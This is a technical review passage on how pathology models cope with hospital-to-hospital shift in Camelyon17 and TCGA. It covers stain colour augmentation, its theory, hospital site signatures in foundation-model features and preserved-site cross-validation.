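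These results are now mainly of historical interest, though they still help in working out what kind of shift the benchmark contains. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* later reached 90.5% at the test hospital by varying the stain colours during training.

The 93.2% figure comes from patches cut from the same 30 slides as the training patches. Koh and colleagues cut overlapping patches, moving only 32 pixels at a time, so many of the patches used for checking probably share pixels with training patches. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well the model would do on new patients at the training hospitals. Some of the drop from 93.2% to 70.3% may come from testing on new patients' tissue rather than from the change of hospital.

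Results also differed between the two held-out hospitals, with plain training scoring almost 15 points higher at the validation hospital than at the test hospital. Part of the gap arises because Koh and colleagues stopped each run when accuracy at the validation hospital was highest. Still, a developer who tested only at the validation hospital would have judged the model much more favourably.

### Why do the results vary so much?

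The ten runs of plain training differed only in their random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the network's starting values. Their accuracy at the test hospital still varied widely. Some models did well at every hospital, but Koh and colleagues found no reliable way to identify them using only the training and validation data. They therefore ask researchers to submit results from ten runs for Camelyon17, instead of three as for the other datasets in their collection.

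Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similar instability across many types of model. On most of the datasets they studied, a model's accuracy on familiar data closely predicted its accuracy on new data. For satellite photographs, for example, the relationship was almost a straight line after a standard rescaling (R² = 0.98). On Camelyon17, however, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to about 95% at the test hospital. Averaging ten runs of each model did not remove the spread.

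One possible reason is that patches from the same slide resemble each other. The test set's 85,054 patches come from only ten slides, so they contain much less information than 85,054 independent images would. If a model handles the colours of one slide poorly, it may misclassify thousands of patches.

Miller and colleagues explored this idea with CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs. They used augmentation to make many similar versions of each of a few images. Accuracy on new data varied far more between models when they built the test set this way than when they built the training set this way. This result fits the explanation, but it doesn't prove that the same thing happens with tissue slides.

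The standard deviations in the table measure how much the results vary when the training is repeated. They do not measure how much the results would vary with ten other slides from the same hospital, or with a different hospital.

### Adding one slide from the test hospital

Koh and colleagues concluded that accuracy was low on the test hospital's slides because of the distribution shift, not because the slides were harder to classify. When they moved one of the hospital's ten slides, chosen at random, from the test set to the training set, average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

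The slide came from one patient and held roughly 5,000 patches, about 6% of the test patches and less than 2% of the new training set. A model can learn from a single slide how the hospital's stain and scanner make tissue look, but it can learn very little about the range of patients treated there. The size of the gain therefore suggests that much of the lost accuracy came from something the hospital's slides have in common, and the stain is the obvious candidate.

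This evidence is indirect because the added slide also contained labelled tumour, which may have happened to look like the tumours on the other nine slides. The results varied even more than before, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Koh and colleagues moved only one slide, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different one would have helped as much.

### How well does the benchmark represent a change in patients?

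Koh and colleagues list patient population among the things that can differ between hospitals, but they call staining the main source of variation in this dataset. They base this on earlier research, including a study in which stain augmentation closed the accuracy gap on a different set of patches from the same slides. They describe the benchmark as a controlled setting for testing whether general-purpose methods can learn to cope with stain variation. Miller and colleagues also attribute the shift largely to staining and imaging. Neither paper measures how much of the lost accuracy comes from differences between patients.

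This would be hard to measure with so few slides, because ten slides can represent at most ten patients. Suppose 30% of the patients at every hospital had tumours with some distinctive appearance. In random samples of ten patients, about one hospital in seven would have at most one such patient, and about one in seven would have five or more. So two hospitals with identical populations could easily look quite different in this benchmark.

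The classes are balanced, so half of every hospital's patches contain tumour. There is therefore no label shift between the hospitals, and the benchmark can't be used to test how a model copes with it.

Balancing also limits the effect of patient population, a hidden confounder that could otherwise make a hospital's stain colour a misleading clue to the disease. When every hospital has the same share of tumour patches, knowing the hospital doesn't help a model predict the label.

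Colour can still mislead a model here, for a different reason. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* plotted the colours of tumour and normal patches at the three training hospitals and found that a simple colour threshold could help a model tell them apart. This is probably because tumours often have large, crowded nuclei, which take up more of the purple dye. A threshold that works at the training hospitals could then fail at a hospital that stains all its tissue darker, even if every hospital had the same kinds of patients.

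Even after balancing, tumours at one hospital could look different from tumours at another, for example because patients there tend to have a different type of breast cancer. In the notation used earlier, P(Y) is fixed but P(X | Y) can vary. These differences are probably smaller than in many real deployments, though, since all the slides show lymph nodes from breast cancer patients in one small country.

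Camelyon17 is poor evidence for the claim by Carvalho and colleagues that a change of hospital also changes the patient population. The claim may well be true in general, but the dataset offers no good way to measure the change or its effect on accuracy. Likewise, good results for augmentation on Camelyon17 are mainly evidence that it can handle unfamiliar staining and scanning. Testing the effect of patients separately would require slides from clearly different patient groups, stained and scanned in the same way by one laboratory.

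## How much does stain colour augmentation help on Camelyon17, and why?

Camelyon17 is close to a best case for augmentation because its hospitals differ visibly in staining, and a short formula can recolour a slide to look roughly as if another laboratory had stained it. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, randomly varying the stain colours during training raised accuracy at the held-out hospital from 65.2% to 90.5%.

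### How stain colour jitter works

Tellez, Balkenhol and colleagues (2018), in *Whole-Slide Mitosis Detection in H&E Breast Histology Using PHH3 as a Reference*, introduced the method under the name stain augmentation. Later papers also call it stain colour jitter or HED jitter. It uses a law of optics: the light that passes through stained tissue falls exponentially with the amount of dye. For one colour channel (red, green or blue),

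$$\frac{I}{I_0} = e^{-Ac}$$

where I₀ is the light entering the tissue, I is the light leaving it, A is the amount of dye and c is how strongly the dye absorbs that colour. Brightness is therefore not proportional to the amount of dye, but its negative logarithm is. This quantity is the optical density:

$$\mathrm{OD} = -\log\frac{I}{I_0} = Ac$$

The optical densities of different dyes add up, so an algorithm can separate them again. It works in four steps:

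1. Convert the pixels P to optical density by taking −log(P + ε), where the tiny number ε avoids the logarithm of zero.
2. Separate the dyes with a matrix M, which lists how strongly each dye absorbs red, green and blue. The amounts of dye are S = −log(P + ε)M⁻¹. M has rows for haematoxylin, eosin and DAB, a brown dye. These slides contain no DAB, so its channel collects whatever the other two can't account for.
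3. Scale and shift the amount of each dye i at random:

$$S'_i = \alpha_i S_i + \beta_i,\qquad \alpha_i \sim U(1-\sigma,\,1+\sigma),\qquad \beta_i \sim U(-\sigma,\,\sigma)$$

4. Convert back to an ordinary image with P′ = exp(−S′M) − ε.

U stands for a uniform distribution, and σ sets the strength of the augmentation. Tellez and colleagues typically used 0.05.

For example, suppose a pixel contains one unit of haematoxylin and no other dye. Haematoxylin's row in M is about (0.64, 0.71, 0.29), so the pixel lets through 53% of red light, 49% of green and 75% of blue, which looks bluish purple. Scaling the haematoxylin by 1.2 changes these figures to 46%, 43% and 71%. The pixel gets darker, as it would if the nucleus had taken up more dye, but the nucleus keeps its shape.

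If two laboratories differed only in how much dye their tissue took up, this scaling would meet the condition of Ilse and colleagues exactly, because it would produce the same image as more dye. But laboratories can also differ in the hue of their haematoxylin, which the scaling can't represent because M is fixed. The random shift β also tints everything in the patch, including bare glass.

Tellez and colleagues tested the method on a detector of dividing cells. They trained it on slides from 18 patients, all stained and scanned in one laboratory, and tested it on 50 tumour regions from other centres. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are correct. Trained with only rotation, scaling, stretching and blur, the detector scored 0.018, too low to be useful. Adding stain augmentation raised the score to 0.412, and adding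 noise and changes in brightness, contrast and colour intensity raised it to 0.613. Each score comes from a single network, using the detection threshold that gave the best score on the test regions, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Training at one hospital and testing at four others

The following year, Tellez, Litjens and colleagues published *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization* (2019), a larger comparison that included the 50 outlined Camelyon17 slides. They developed the tumour detector using only Radboud's ten slides, four for training and the rest for validation and internal testing. They then tested it on the 40 slides from the other four hospitals. The table gives the average AUROC over five training runs. Every row after the first also includes blur, noise and small changes of shape.

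| Augmentation | Canisius-Wilhelmina | LabPON | Rijnstate | Utrecht |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and mirroring only | 0.811 | 0.563 | 0.790 | 0.406 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.899 | 0.634 | 0.741 | 0.177 |
| The same, plus light stain jitter (σ = 0.05) | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.946 | 0.968 |
| The same, plus strong changes of hue and saturation | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.929 | 0.973 |
| Brightness and contrast, on greyscale images | 0.956 | 0.962 | 0.935 | 0.961 |

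The score of 0.177 in the Utrecht column means the detector ranked tumour patches above normal ones only about 18% of the time, far below chance. The standard deviation across the five runs was only 0.047, so the low score wasn't due to one unlucky network. The detector had probably learned a colour rule that worked on Radboud's slides but tended to rank patches in the wrong order on Utrecht's.

Varying the colours fixed most of this, even though the training slides came from one laboratory. Tellez and colleagues concluded that the laboratories differed mainly in colour rather than tissue structure. This is better evidence about what makes up the Camelyon17 shift than the benchmark's original experiments provided. AUROC was between 0.946 and 0.976 at all four hospitals, so little lost performance remains that differences between patients could explain, at least on these 40 slides.

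The augmentation did not have to imitate the chemistry of staining. Ordinary changes of hue and saturation worked about as well as changes to the separated dyes. Tellez and colleagues describe the requirement in terms of coverage. If φ stands for a range of colours, the augmented training images should satisfy

$$\phi_{\text{augment}} \supseteq \phi_{\text{train}} \quad\text{and}\quad \phi_{\text{augment}} \supseteq \phi_{\text{test}}$$

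A developer can't check the second part without images from the new hospital, so in practice people use a wide range of colours and hope it is wide enough. Colour augmentation did little harm here, lowering average performance on new slides from the original laboratory by less than 1%.

The greyscale row shows that removing colour and varying brightness and contrast worked nearly as well as varying the colour. On the four lymph-node sets, then, a detector seems to lose almost nothing by ignoring colour. Randomising colour is therefore unlikely to destroy information the detector needs, which is part of why it works so well on Camelyon17. Tellez and colleagues call the greyscale results mediocre and infer that colour carries useful information, but they were ranking methods across nine test sets, including prostate and bowel tissue.

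### Results on the standard benchmark

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* compared stain jitter with other methods on the benchmark's usual split, which has three training hospitals. The table gives patch accuracy averaged over 20 training runs, with standard errors in brackets.

| Method | Held-out hospital | Training hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 65.2% (2.6) | 89.3% (2.0) |
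| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 60.9% (2.2) | 84.7% (2.6) |
| MixUp (blends pairs of images) | 69.4% (2.1) | 86.9% (2.2) |
| LISA (mixes same-label images from different hospitals) | 73.6% (1.4) | 91.0% (1.6) |
| RandAugment (random edits from a general list) | 75.3% (1.7) | 94.9% (1.0) |
| Stain colour jitter | 90.5% (0.9) | 96.7% (0.1) |

Stain jitter beat the best alternative by 15 points. It also shrank the gap between the training hospitals and the held-out one from 24 points to 6. Three methods that penalise differences between hospitals, including IRM and a version of CORAL, scored between 62% and 65%, no better than plain training. CutMix did worse than plain training, possibly because it mixes up the shapes of cells.

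The same paper also reports results for a much larger network, a version of the image-and-text model CLIP fine-tuned on the Camelyon17 patches. Without stain jitter it reached 96.0% at the held-out hospital, well above the smaller network with jitter. Adding jitter raised this to 97.1%. That removes more than a quarter of the remaining errors, but the gain is only 1.1 points, compared with 25 for the smaller network. Pretraining on a huge and varied collection of images had apparently solved most of the problem that stain jitter solves for a network trained from scratch.

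### Newer ways of varying the stain

Work from 2026 has improved on simple jitter in some tests, by searching for difficult colours or by copying the appearance of other slides.

Hong (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, replaced random changes with the most damaging ones. The method, called CASA, separates each image into the colours of its dyes W and their amounts h. It then searches for changes δ that make the model's error as large as possible within set limits, and trains the model on the result:

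$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta_W\rVert\le\tau_W,\ \lVert\delta_h\rVert\le\tau_H}\ \ell\Big(f_\theta\big(I_0\,e^{-(W+\delta_W)\,(h\odot(1+\delta_h))}\big),\,y\Big)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. Unlike ordinary stain jitter, CASA can change a dye's hue as well as its amount.

Averaged over five training runs, CASA reached 93.9% at the held-out hospital, compared with 88.4% for strong stain jitter (σ = 0.2), 80.4% for light jitter (σ = 0.05) and 63.9% for plain training. If the reported ± figures are standard deviations, CASA's lead over strong jitter is less than two standard errors, so the ranking is uncertain. There is stronger evidence that CASA is more consistent, since its results varied by 1.6 points between runs, compared with 7.3 for strong jitter.

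CASA's stain parameters and its adversarial search both seem to matter. An adversarial method that changed general image properties such as contrast and sharpness scored 56.4%, below plain training. A method that changed the same stain parameters as CASA, but to lower the model's error rather than raise it, scored 71.4%.

Hong describes these scores as slide-level accuracy, so they can't be compared with the patch-level figures above. Suppose a model classifies 95% of 9,000 patches from one slide correctly and 55% of 1,000 patches from another. Its patch-level accuracy is 91%, but the average of its accuracies on the two slides is 75%.

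CASA's "coverage guarantee" is weaker than it sounds. Hong measured the stain in n = 1,000 training images and set each limit near the 99.7th percentile of the variation found. This percentile includes a safety margin of

$$\varepsilon_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/0.05)}{2n}} \approx 0.047$$

The margin comes from a theorem about how closely a sample resembles the distribution that produced it. Hong concludes that the stain of a new hospital will fall within the limits with at least 95% confidence. But all 1,000 images came from the three training hospitals, so the theorem applies at most to further images from those three. A fourth hospital's stain could fall outside the limits, and extra images from the first three would not reveal this. The width of the limits may matter more in practice, since they allow a dye's colour to rotate by 20° and its amount to fall almost to zero or nearly double.

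In *Stylizing ViT*, Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to redraw one patch in the style of another while keeping the first patch's tissue structure. They used the benchmark's usual split and patch-level accuracy. Ordinary colour jitter alone reached 90.2%, almost the same as the 90.5% from stain jitter in the earlier paper. Adding the redrawn patches raised accuracy to 95.7%.

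Most of this gain did not depend on using Stylizing ViT. SANet, an older style-transfer method, reached 95.6% when added to the same colour jitter, although it scored far worse on a measure of how well the redrawn patches kept their structure and matched the intended style. Fairly crude redrawing therefore appears to be good enough on Camelyon17. On a second dataset, where the task was to tell two types of tissue apart, SANet reduced accuracy from 76.1% to 58.8% while Stylizing ViT increased it to 89.1%, so a method that works on Camelyon17 may still damage features that other tasks need.

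A much simpler method followed in August. Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked*, recoloured each training image with a probability of 30%, giving it the average colour and contrast of another training image chosen at random. For every colour channel, their method, Colorist, computes

$$x' = (x-\mu_c)\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_c} + \mu_s$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel, in the original image (c) and in the one that supplies the style (s). Every structure stays in place, but tumour patches tend to be more purple, and Colorist may give one the average colour of normal tissue. The greyscale results suggest that this does little harm on lymph nodes.

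On Camelyon17, standard colour jitter scored 94%, Colorist 93% and training without augmentation 63%. The paper's argument that standard jitter provides too little variety for difficult shifts therefore did not hold there, and Colorist's advantage came from other datasets. The comparison did not include augmentations designed specifically for stains.

| New method | How the paper tested it | No augmentation | Colour or stain jitter | New method |
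|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylizing ViT, added to jitter | Three training hospitals, patch accuracy | 59.6% | 90.2% | 95.7% |
| CASA | Three training hospitals, slide-level accuracy | 63.9% | 88.4% | 93.9% |
| Colorist | Four training hospitals, balanced accuracy | 63% | 94% | 93% |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on tumour and normal patches, should be almost the same as ordinary accuracy here because half of the test patches contain tumour. Colorist's tests also used a fourth hospital for training, which is a bigger difference. In every row, though, simple jitter accounted for most of the improvement over no augmentation.

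### Which features should an augmentation change?

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* also offers a theory of why stain jitter does better than other augmentations. The theory sorts input features by whether they vary between environments and whether they predict the label in general.

| | Similar at every hospital | Varies between hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicts the label** | Object features, such as the basic look of tumour cells | Robust hospital-dependent features, such as tumour features linked to cancer stage |
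| **Does not predict the label** | Noise, such as which way up a patch is | Spurious hospital-dependent features, such as stain colour |

A generic augmentation, such as flipping, changes only the noise. A domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that varies between hospitals, including the useful features. Stain jitter is meant to be a targeted augmentation, which randomises the spurious hospital-dependent features and leaves the robust ones alone.

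The theory compares the three in a simple linear model. Each hospital has its own average value for every hospital-dependent feature, and these averages vary between hospitals with variance τ². Within a hospital, individual examples scatter around the average with variance σ². The ratio γ² = τ²/σ² is large when hospitals differ a lot compared with the examples inside them. The outcome is

$$y = \beta_{\text{obj}}\cdot x_{\text{obj}} + \beta_{\text{robust}}\cdot \mu_{\text{robust}} + \text{noise}$$

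where μ_robust contains the hospital's averages for the robust features and each β contains the weights that the features deserve. The model sees only the scattered features, never the averages themselves.

Training uses unlimited data from each of D hospitals, but D is small, so a model can still learn from coincidences between hospitals. If the hospital with the highest outcomes also happens to have the darkest stain, the model may treat dark stain as a sign of a high outcome. More patients from the same hospitals would show the same pattern, so only data from additional hospitals can reveal that it is a coincidence.

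The theorems concern excess error, the expected squared error at new hospitals beyond that of the best possible linear model. Theorem 1 covers plain training when there are fewer hospitals than hospital-dependent features (p_dom):

$$\text{excess error} \;\ge\; \frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}\left(1-\frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\right)$$

The reason is that the averages of D hospitals vary in at most D directions, and the data contain no information about the true weights in the remaining directions. Generic augmentation has the same limit, because with unlimited data it produces the same model.

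By Theorem 4, the excess error with domain-invariant augmentation is exactly the fraction in front of the bracket, however many hospitals take part in training. This is because the model has lost the robust features, and training on more hospitals can't restore them.

Theorem 2 gives an upper limit for targeted augmentation. For any r between 0 and 1, and provided that γ² > 1,

$$\text{excess error} \;\le\; \frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{D}+\frac{2\,(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{robust}})}{D\,(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right)$$

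This limit depends on the number of robust features, p_robust, and not on the possibly huge number of spurious ones. It shrinks towards zero as hospitals are added. But it holds only when

$$D > \frac{2\,(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{robust}})}{(1-r)^2}$$

### What the theory implies for three hospitals

Suppose that τ² = 1, γ² = 10 and ‖β_robust‖ = 1, with 5 robust and 500 spurious hospital-dependent features. The fraction in front of the brackets is then 10/11, or 0.909. With three training hospitals, as in Camelyon17:

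- **Plain training or generic augmentation:** the excess error is at least 0.909 × (1 − 3/505) = 0.904.
- **Domain-invariant augmentation:** the excess error is exactly 0.909.
- **Targeted augmentation:** Theorem 2 gives no guarantee, because its condition requires more than about 107 hospitals.

A model that ignored every hospital-dependent feature would also have an excess error of 0.909. So the plain model, trained on data from three hospitals, could be at best slightly better than one that had learned nothing from these features.

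With 108 hospitals, the guarantee's upper limit would still be about 0.87, which is too high to be useful. It falls to about 0.05 with 200 hospitals. For three hospitals, the reasoning behind Theorem 1 also gives a lower limit for targeted augmentation. Three hospitals cover at most three of the five robust directions, and targeted augmentation can't make up for the missing ones, so the excess error is at least 0.909 × (1 − 3/5) = 0.364.

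The guarantees are cautious. In the paper's simulations, which used these same values, targeted augmentation had a clear advantage even outside the range that the theorems cover. With a small dataset of 5,000 examples in total, generic augmentation helped too, because it stopped the model from memorising individual examples. When there were also few hospitals, even randomising all the hospital-dependent features beat plain training.

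In the linear model, robust hospital-dependent features are worth keeping because a hospital's averages raise or lower its typical outcome. This part of the model fits Camelyon17 poorly, since balanced classes make the typical outcome the same at every hospital. The paper acknowledges this and points instead to the colour threshold described earlier. The below-chance results at Utrecht suggest the same mechanism. The theory is a good argument for randomising stain colour, but its numbers don't predict how much accuracy Camelyon17 models will gain.

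### Does keeping the useful features matter?

The theory's most distinctive claim is that an augmentation should preserve the robust hospital-dependent features. The paper tested this claim on wildlife photographs and birdsong recordings, but not on Camelyon17.

For the photographs, the targeted augmentation cut out each animal and pasted it onto a background from a camera that had also recorded that species. This changed the details of the scene but roughly preserved the habitat, which helps identify the species. A less selective version used backgrounds from any camera. For birdsong, the targeted version pasted calls onto recordings from the same region, and the less selective version used recordings from any region. The table gives macro F1, the F1 score averaged over all species, on data from cameras or microphones not used in training.

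| Training | Wildlife photographs | Birdsong |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Any background | 34.7% | 33.7% |
| Background with a suitable habitat | 36.5% | 37.8% |

Keeping the habitat helped on both datasets, but the less selective version already gave 4.5 of the 6.3 points gained on wildlife and 5.9 of the 10.0 points gained on birdsong. Most of the benefit came from breaking the link with irrelevant backgrounds, and a smaller part came from keeping the useful ones.

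A comparable test on Camelyon17 would need an augmentation that also randomised tumour features linked to cancer stage. LISA comes closest among the methods in the benchmark table because it mixes patches from different hospitals. It scored 17 points below stain jitter, but it also differs from jitter in how well it varies the stain, so we can't tell from this result how much of the gap comes from lost tumour features.

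The distinction matters when a developer chooses augmentations by how well they hide the environment (here, the hospital), as in the procedure of Ilse and colleagues. A classifier that guesses the hospital can use real differences between the tumours as well as the stain. Suppose one hospital's tumours tend to have larger nuclei. An edit that distorted the size of nuclei would score well because it made the hospital harder to guess, but it would also make tumours harder to recognise. Ilse and colleagues guard against this by requiring that every candidate leave the content intact. The developer must then already know which differences are content, because the classifier's score doesn't show this.

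Other researchers have tried to reduce the expertise this takes. In *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that stain jitter requires specialist knowledge and is of no use for data without stains. Their method blends each training image with an image from another environment, mixing both the pixels and the strengths of the spatial frequencies. Mixing the frequency strengths affects the overall look more than the layout. They report an accuracy on Camelyon17 4.9 points above that of earlier generic methods. However, the method needs unlabelled images from the target hospital in place of specialist knowledge about how those images differ. They also acknowledge that mixing pixels can alter the features that predict the label.

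Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, instead used a language model to supply the expertise. Their system asks the developer where the model will be used, picks likely shifts from a catalogue of simulated ones, tests the model on them, and recommends augmentations. For Camelyon17 it recommended augmentations aimed at differences in staining and tissue preparation. Retraining with these recovered up to 15% of the accuracy lost at the held-out hospital, consistently more than a general-purpose augmentation scheme. The language model could identify the kind of shift from a description of the task, probably because variation in staining is so well documented.

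## Does a hospital's signature survive colour correction?

Varying the stain colours during training recovers most of the accuracy that a detector loses at a new hospital in Camelyon17. The detector may still be able to distinguish the hospitals, because scanners also differ in sharpness, software compresses files differently, and laboratories cut tissue to different thicknesses. Any information in an image, or in a model's representation of it, that reveals the hospital is a site signature. If a signature remains after colour augmentation or correction, a model may still use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

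### Normalising colours instead of varying them

Stain normalisation recolours every image to match a common reference. Reinhard's method gives each image the same average colour and spread of colours as the reference. Macenko's method, designed for tissue slides, estimates the colours of the two dyes in an image and the amount of each dye at every pixel, then redraws the image with the dye colours of the reference. Converting every image to greyscale is a cruder version of the same idea.

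Normalisation narrows the range of colours, and a developer has to apply it to every new image as well as to the training data, while stain augmentation widens the range and affects only training. Perfect normalisation would remove any colour difference a model could learn from. Augmentation leaves the difference in the original images but trains the model not to depend on it. Both methods change only colour, so sharpness and compression stay much the same.

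### Identifying the hospital in the Cancer Genome Atlas

In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) tested whether colour correction hides which hospital a slide came from. They studied more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer, using the Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of over 20,000 slide images from many hospitals and tissue banks.

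One network learned to identify which site had submitted each slide. Its AUROC for distinguishing each site from the rest, averaged across sites, ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for kidney cancer. A second network, which received only clinical data about the patients and their tumours, averaged 0.623. The recorded differences between patients therefore explain little of the first network's success, although unrecorded ones could explain more.

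Normalisation made the sites only somewhat harder to identify. The average AUROC stayed above 0.850 for every cancer under every method, and fell most under greyscale. Colour augmentation didn't hide the site either, even in a strong version that multiplied hue and saturation by random factors between 0.7 and 1.3.

Texture is one likely reason a hospital's signature survives colour correction. Howard and colleagues measured how the brightness of each pixel relates to that of its neighbours, which captures properties such as graininess and contrast. In breast cancer images, these measures all still differed more between sites after normalisation than any simple colour statistic did. Developers can't safely remove these differences, because texture also carries information about the tumour.

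Howard and colleagues nevertheless think staining is the main source of the signature. Their evidence includes a simulation with slides from one hospital, in which a network had to pick out 23 target slides from 69. Raising the hue, saturation and brightness of the targets by at most 5% was enough for the network to identify them perfectly, and no normalisation method brought the AUROC below 0.934. The simulation shows that a slight colour change can create a signature that survives normalisation. It is weaker evidence that real hospitals differ mainly in this way, because it did not include differences in scanning or compression.

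### Do large pretrained models discard the signature?

Instead of training a tissue classifier from scratch, many developers now start from a pathology foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge collection of mostly unlabelled tissue images. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, called its features, and the developer trains a small classifier on these. Foundation models are often trained on augmented images from many hospitals, so their features might be expected to contain little trace of any particular hospital.

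Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, found that none of the nine models they examined eliminated batch effects. They trained simple classifiers to predict the hospital from a patch's features and tested them on other patients. On CAMELYON16, an earlier collection of lymph-node slides from two of the five Camelyon17 hospitals, a linear classifier identified the hospital almost perfectly. On lung cancer slides from five TCGA sites, where guessing would give about 20% accuracy, its accuracy exceeded 90% for most models.

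Kömen and colleagues then normalised the patches with the Reinhard and Macenko methods before computing the features. Accuracy in identifying the hospital remained above 97% on CAMELYON16 and above 80% on the lung slides for most models. Methods that compare a patch with its nearest neighbours lost more accuracy than the linear classifier did. The researchers infer that normalisation removes the most prominent part of the signature and leaves subtler traces.

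The scanner may account for some of the hospital signature that remains after colour correction. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) plotted the features that the model Phikon-v2 produced for slides from the five Camelyon hospitals. Features from the three hospitals that shared a scanner type formed one cluster, while those from the other two formed separate clusters. However, the slides were unnormalised and scanners also affect colour, so colour differences may explain some of this grouping.

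### Measuring which signal dominates

A model can encode the hospital faintly or strongly. To measure the difference, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the robustness index. For every patch, they found the 50 other patches with the most similar features, and then calculated

$$R_{50} = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same hospital}}$$

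with both numbers added up over all patches. If a typical patch had 30 neighbours with its cancer type and 40 from its hospital, the index would be 0.75. A value above 1 means that cancer type shapes the neighbourhoods more than the hospital does.

"Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences" tested ten public models on 2,000 TCGA patches from five cancer types and five centres. Its robustness index is above 1 when a model's features reflect biology more than the medical centre. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, scoring 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A linear classifier using Virchow2's features still identified the hospital about 96% of the time, so an index above 1 doesn't mean that the hospital's signature is gone.

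The ratio has a flaw: a neighbour that matches on both cancer type and hospital adds to both totals, although it gives no hint of which similarity brought it close. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, fixed this in PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 tissue classes from 34 medical centres. Its version of the index is

$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

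where SO counts neighbours with the same class from another hospital, and OS counts neighbours with another class from the same hospital. The index runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the hospital never wins the comparison. All 20 models fell short. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives their range as 0.463 to 0.877. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the benchmark's creators work, the features revealed the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy.

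The new index has a weakness of its own, which matters most on Camelyon. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, showed that only 10% to 46% of the Camelyon patches, depending on the model, had any neighbour of either informative kind. The index silently ignores the rest. They proposed a margin that exists for every patch:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}$$

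Here d_SO is a patch's average distance to the five nearest patches of the same class from another hospital, and d_OS is its average distance to the five nearest patches of another class from the same hospital. A negative margin means the patch is closer, on average, to the other-class patches from its own hospital than to the same-class patches from another hospital.

Of the 20 pathology models tested on Camelyon, Virchow2 tied for the best median, but 13% of patches still had a margin of zero or less. For Hibou-L, the worst model, 99% did. A general-purpose image model not specialised in pathology had a better median than 11 of the 20, so training on tissue doesn't necessarily make the hospital's signature less prominent.

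### When does a signature do harm?

These results show only that the signature is present. A model may not use it, and using it causes errors only if the signature's link to the diagnosis changes.

Suppose hospitals A and B supply equal numbers of patches, and 80% of A's contain tumour, compared with 20% of B's. A model that labels every patch from A as tumour and every patch from B as normal is right 80% of the time. Its accuracy stays at 80% on new patches from the same hospitals as long as the proportions hold, but falls to 20% if the proportions swap. At a third hospital, its accuracy depends on whether the images look more like A's or B's. This shortcut would not exist if both hospitals had the same share of tumour patches, as in the balanced Camelyon17 benchmark.

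A classifier's ability to detect the hospital is a poor measure of how well colour augmentation works. Hospitals remain almost perfectly identifiable in normalised Camelyon slides, yet colour jitter greatly improves accuracy there. Jitter can stop a model from relying on a misleading link between colour and label even when the hospital remains identifiable.

Most real collections are unbalanced. Howard and colleagues found that cancer stage varied between sites for all six TCGA cancers they studied. For breast cancer, age, ancestry, hormone-receptor status and the share of patients whose disease had progressed within three years also varied. A model that recognises the site can therefore use it to help predict any of these.

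### Testing on hospitals the model has not seen

To find out how much models gain from this head start, Howard and colleagues compared two ways of splitting the data. The usual way mixes patients from all sites, so that a model meets the same sites in training and testing. The alternative, preserved-site cross-validation, keeps each site on one side of the split:

1. For the outcome to predict, such as a mutation, count how many patients with and without it each site contributed.
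2. Assign each whole site to one of three groups, called folds, so that the folds have as similar a mix of outcomes as possible.
3. Train a model on two folds and test it on the third.
4. Repeat until every fold has served once as the test set, and average the scores.

The second step is an optimisation problem. Let n_{s,f} be the number of patients from site s with outcome f, and let m_{s,c} be 1 if site s goes into fold c and 0 otherwise. With k folds, the best assignment minimises

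$$\sum_{f,c}\left(\sum_s m_{s,c}\,n_{s,f} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_s n_{s,f}\right)^2$$

For example, if 90 patients have the mutation and 210 don't, each of three folds should contain 30 patients with it and 70 without. A fold with 33 and 67 adds 3² + 3² = 18 to the total. Without this balancing, one fold might contain nearly all the patients with the mutation, which would distort the scores. Howard and colleagues matched the mix of the ordinary folds exactly for 32 of their 58 outcomes. Noticeable imbalances remained for seven, all in colorectal cancer.

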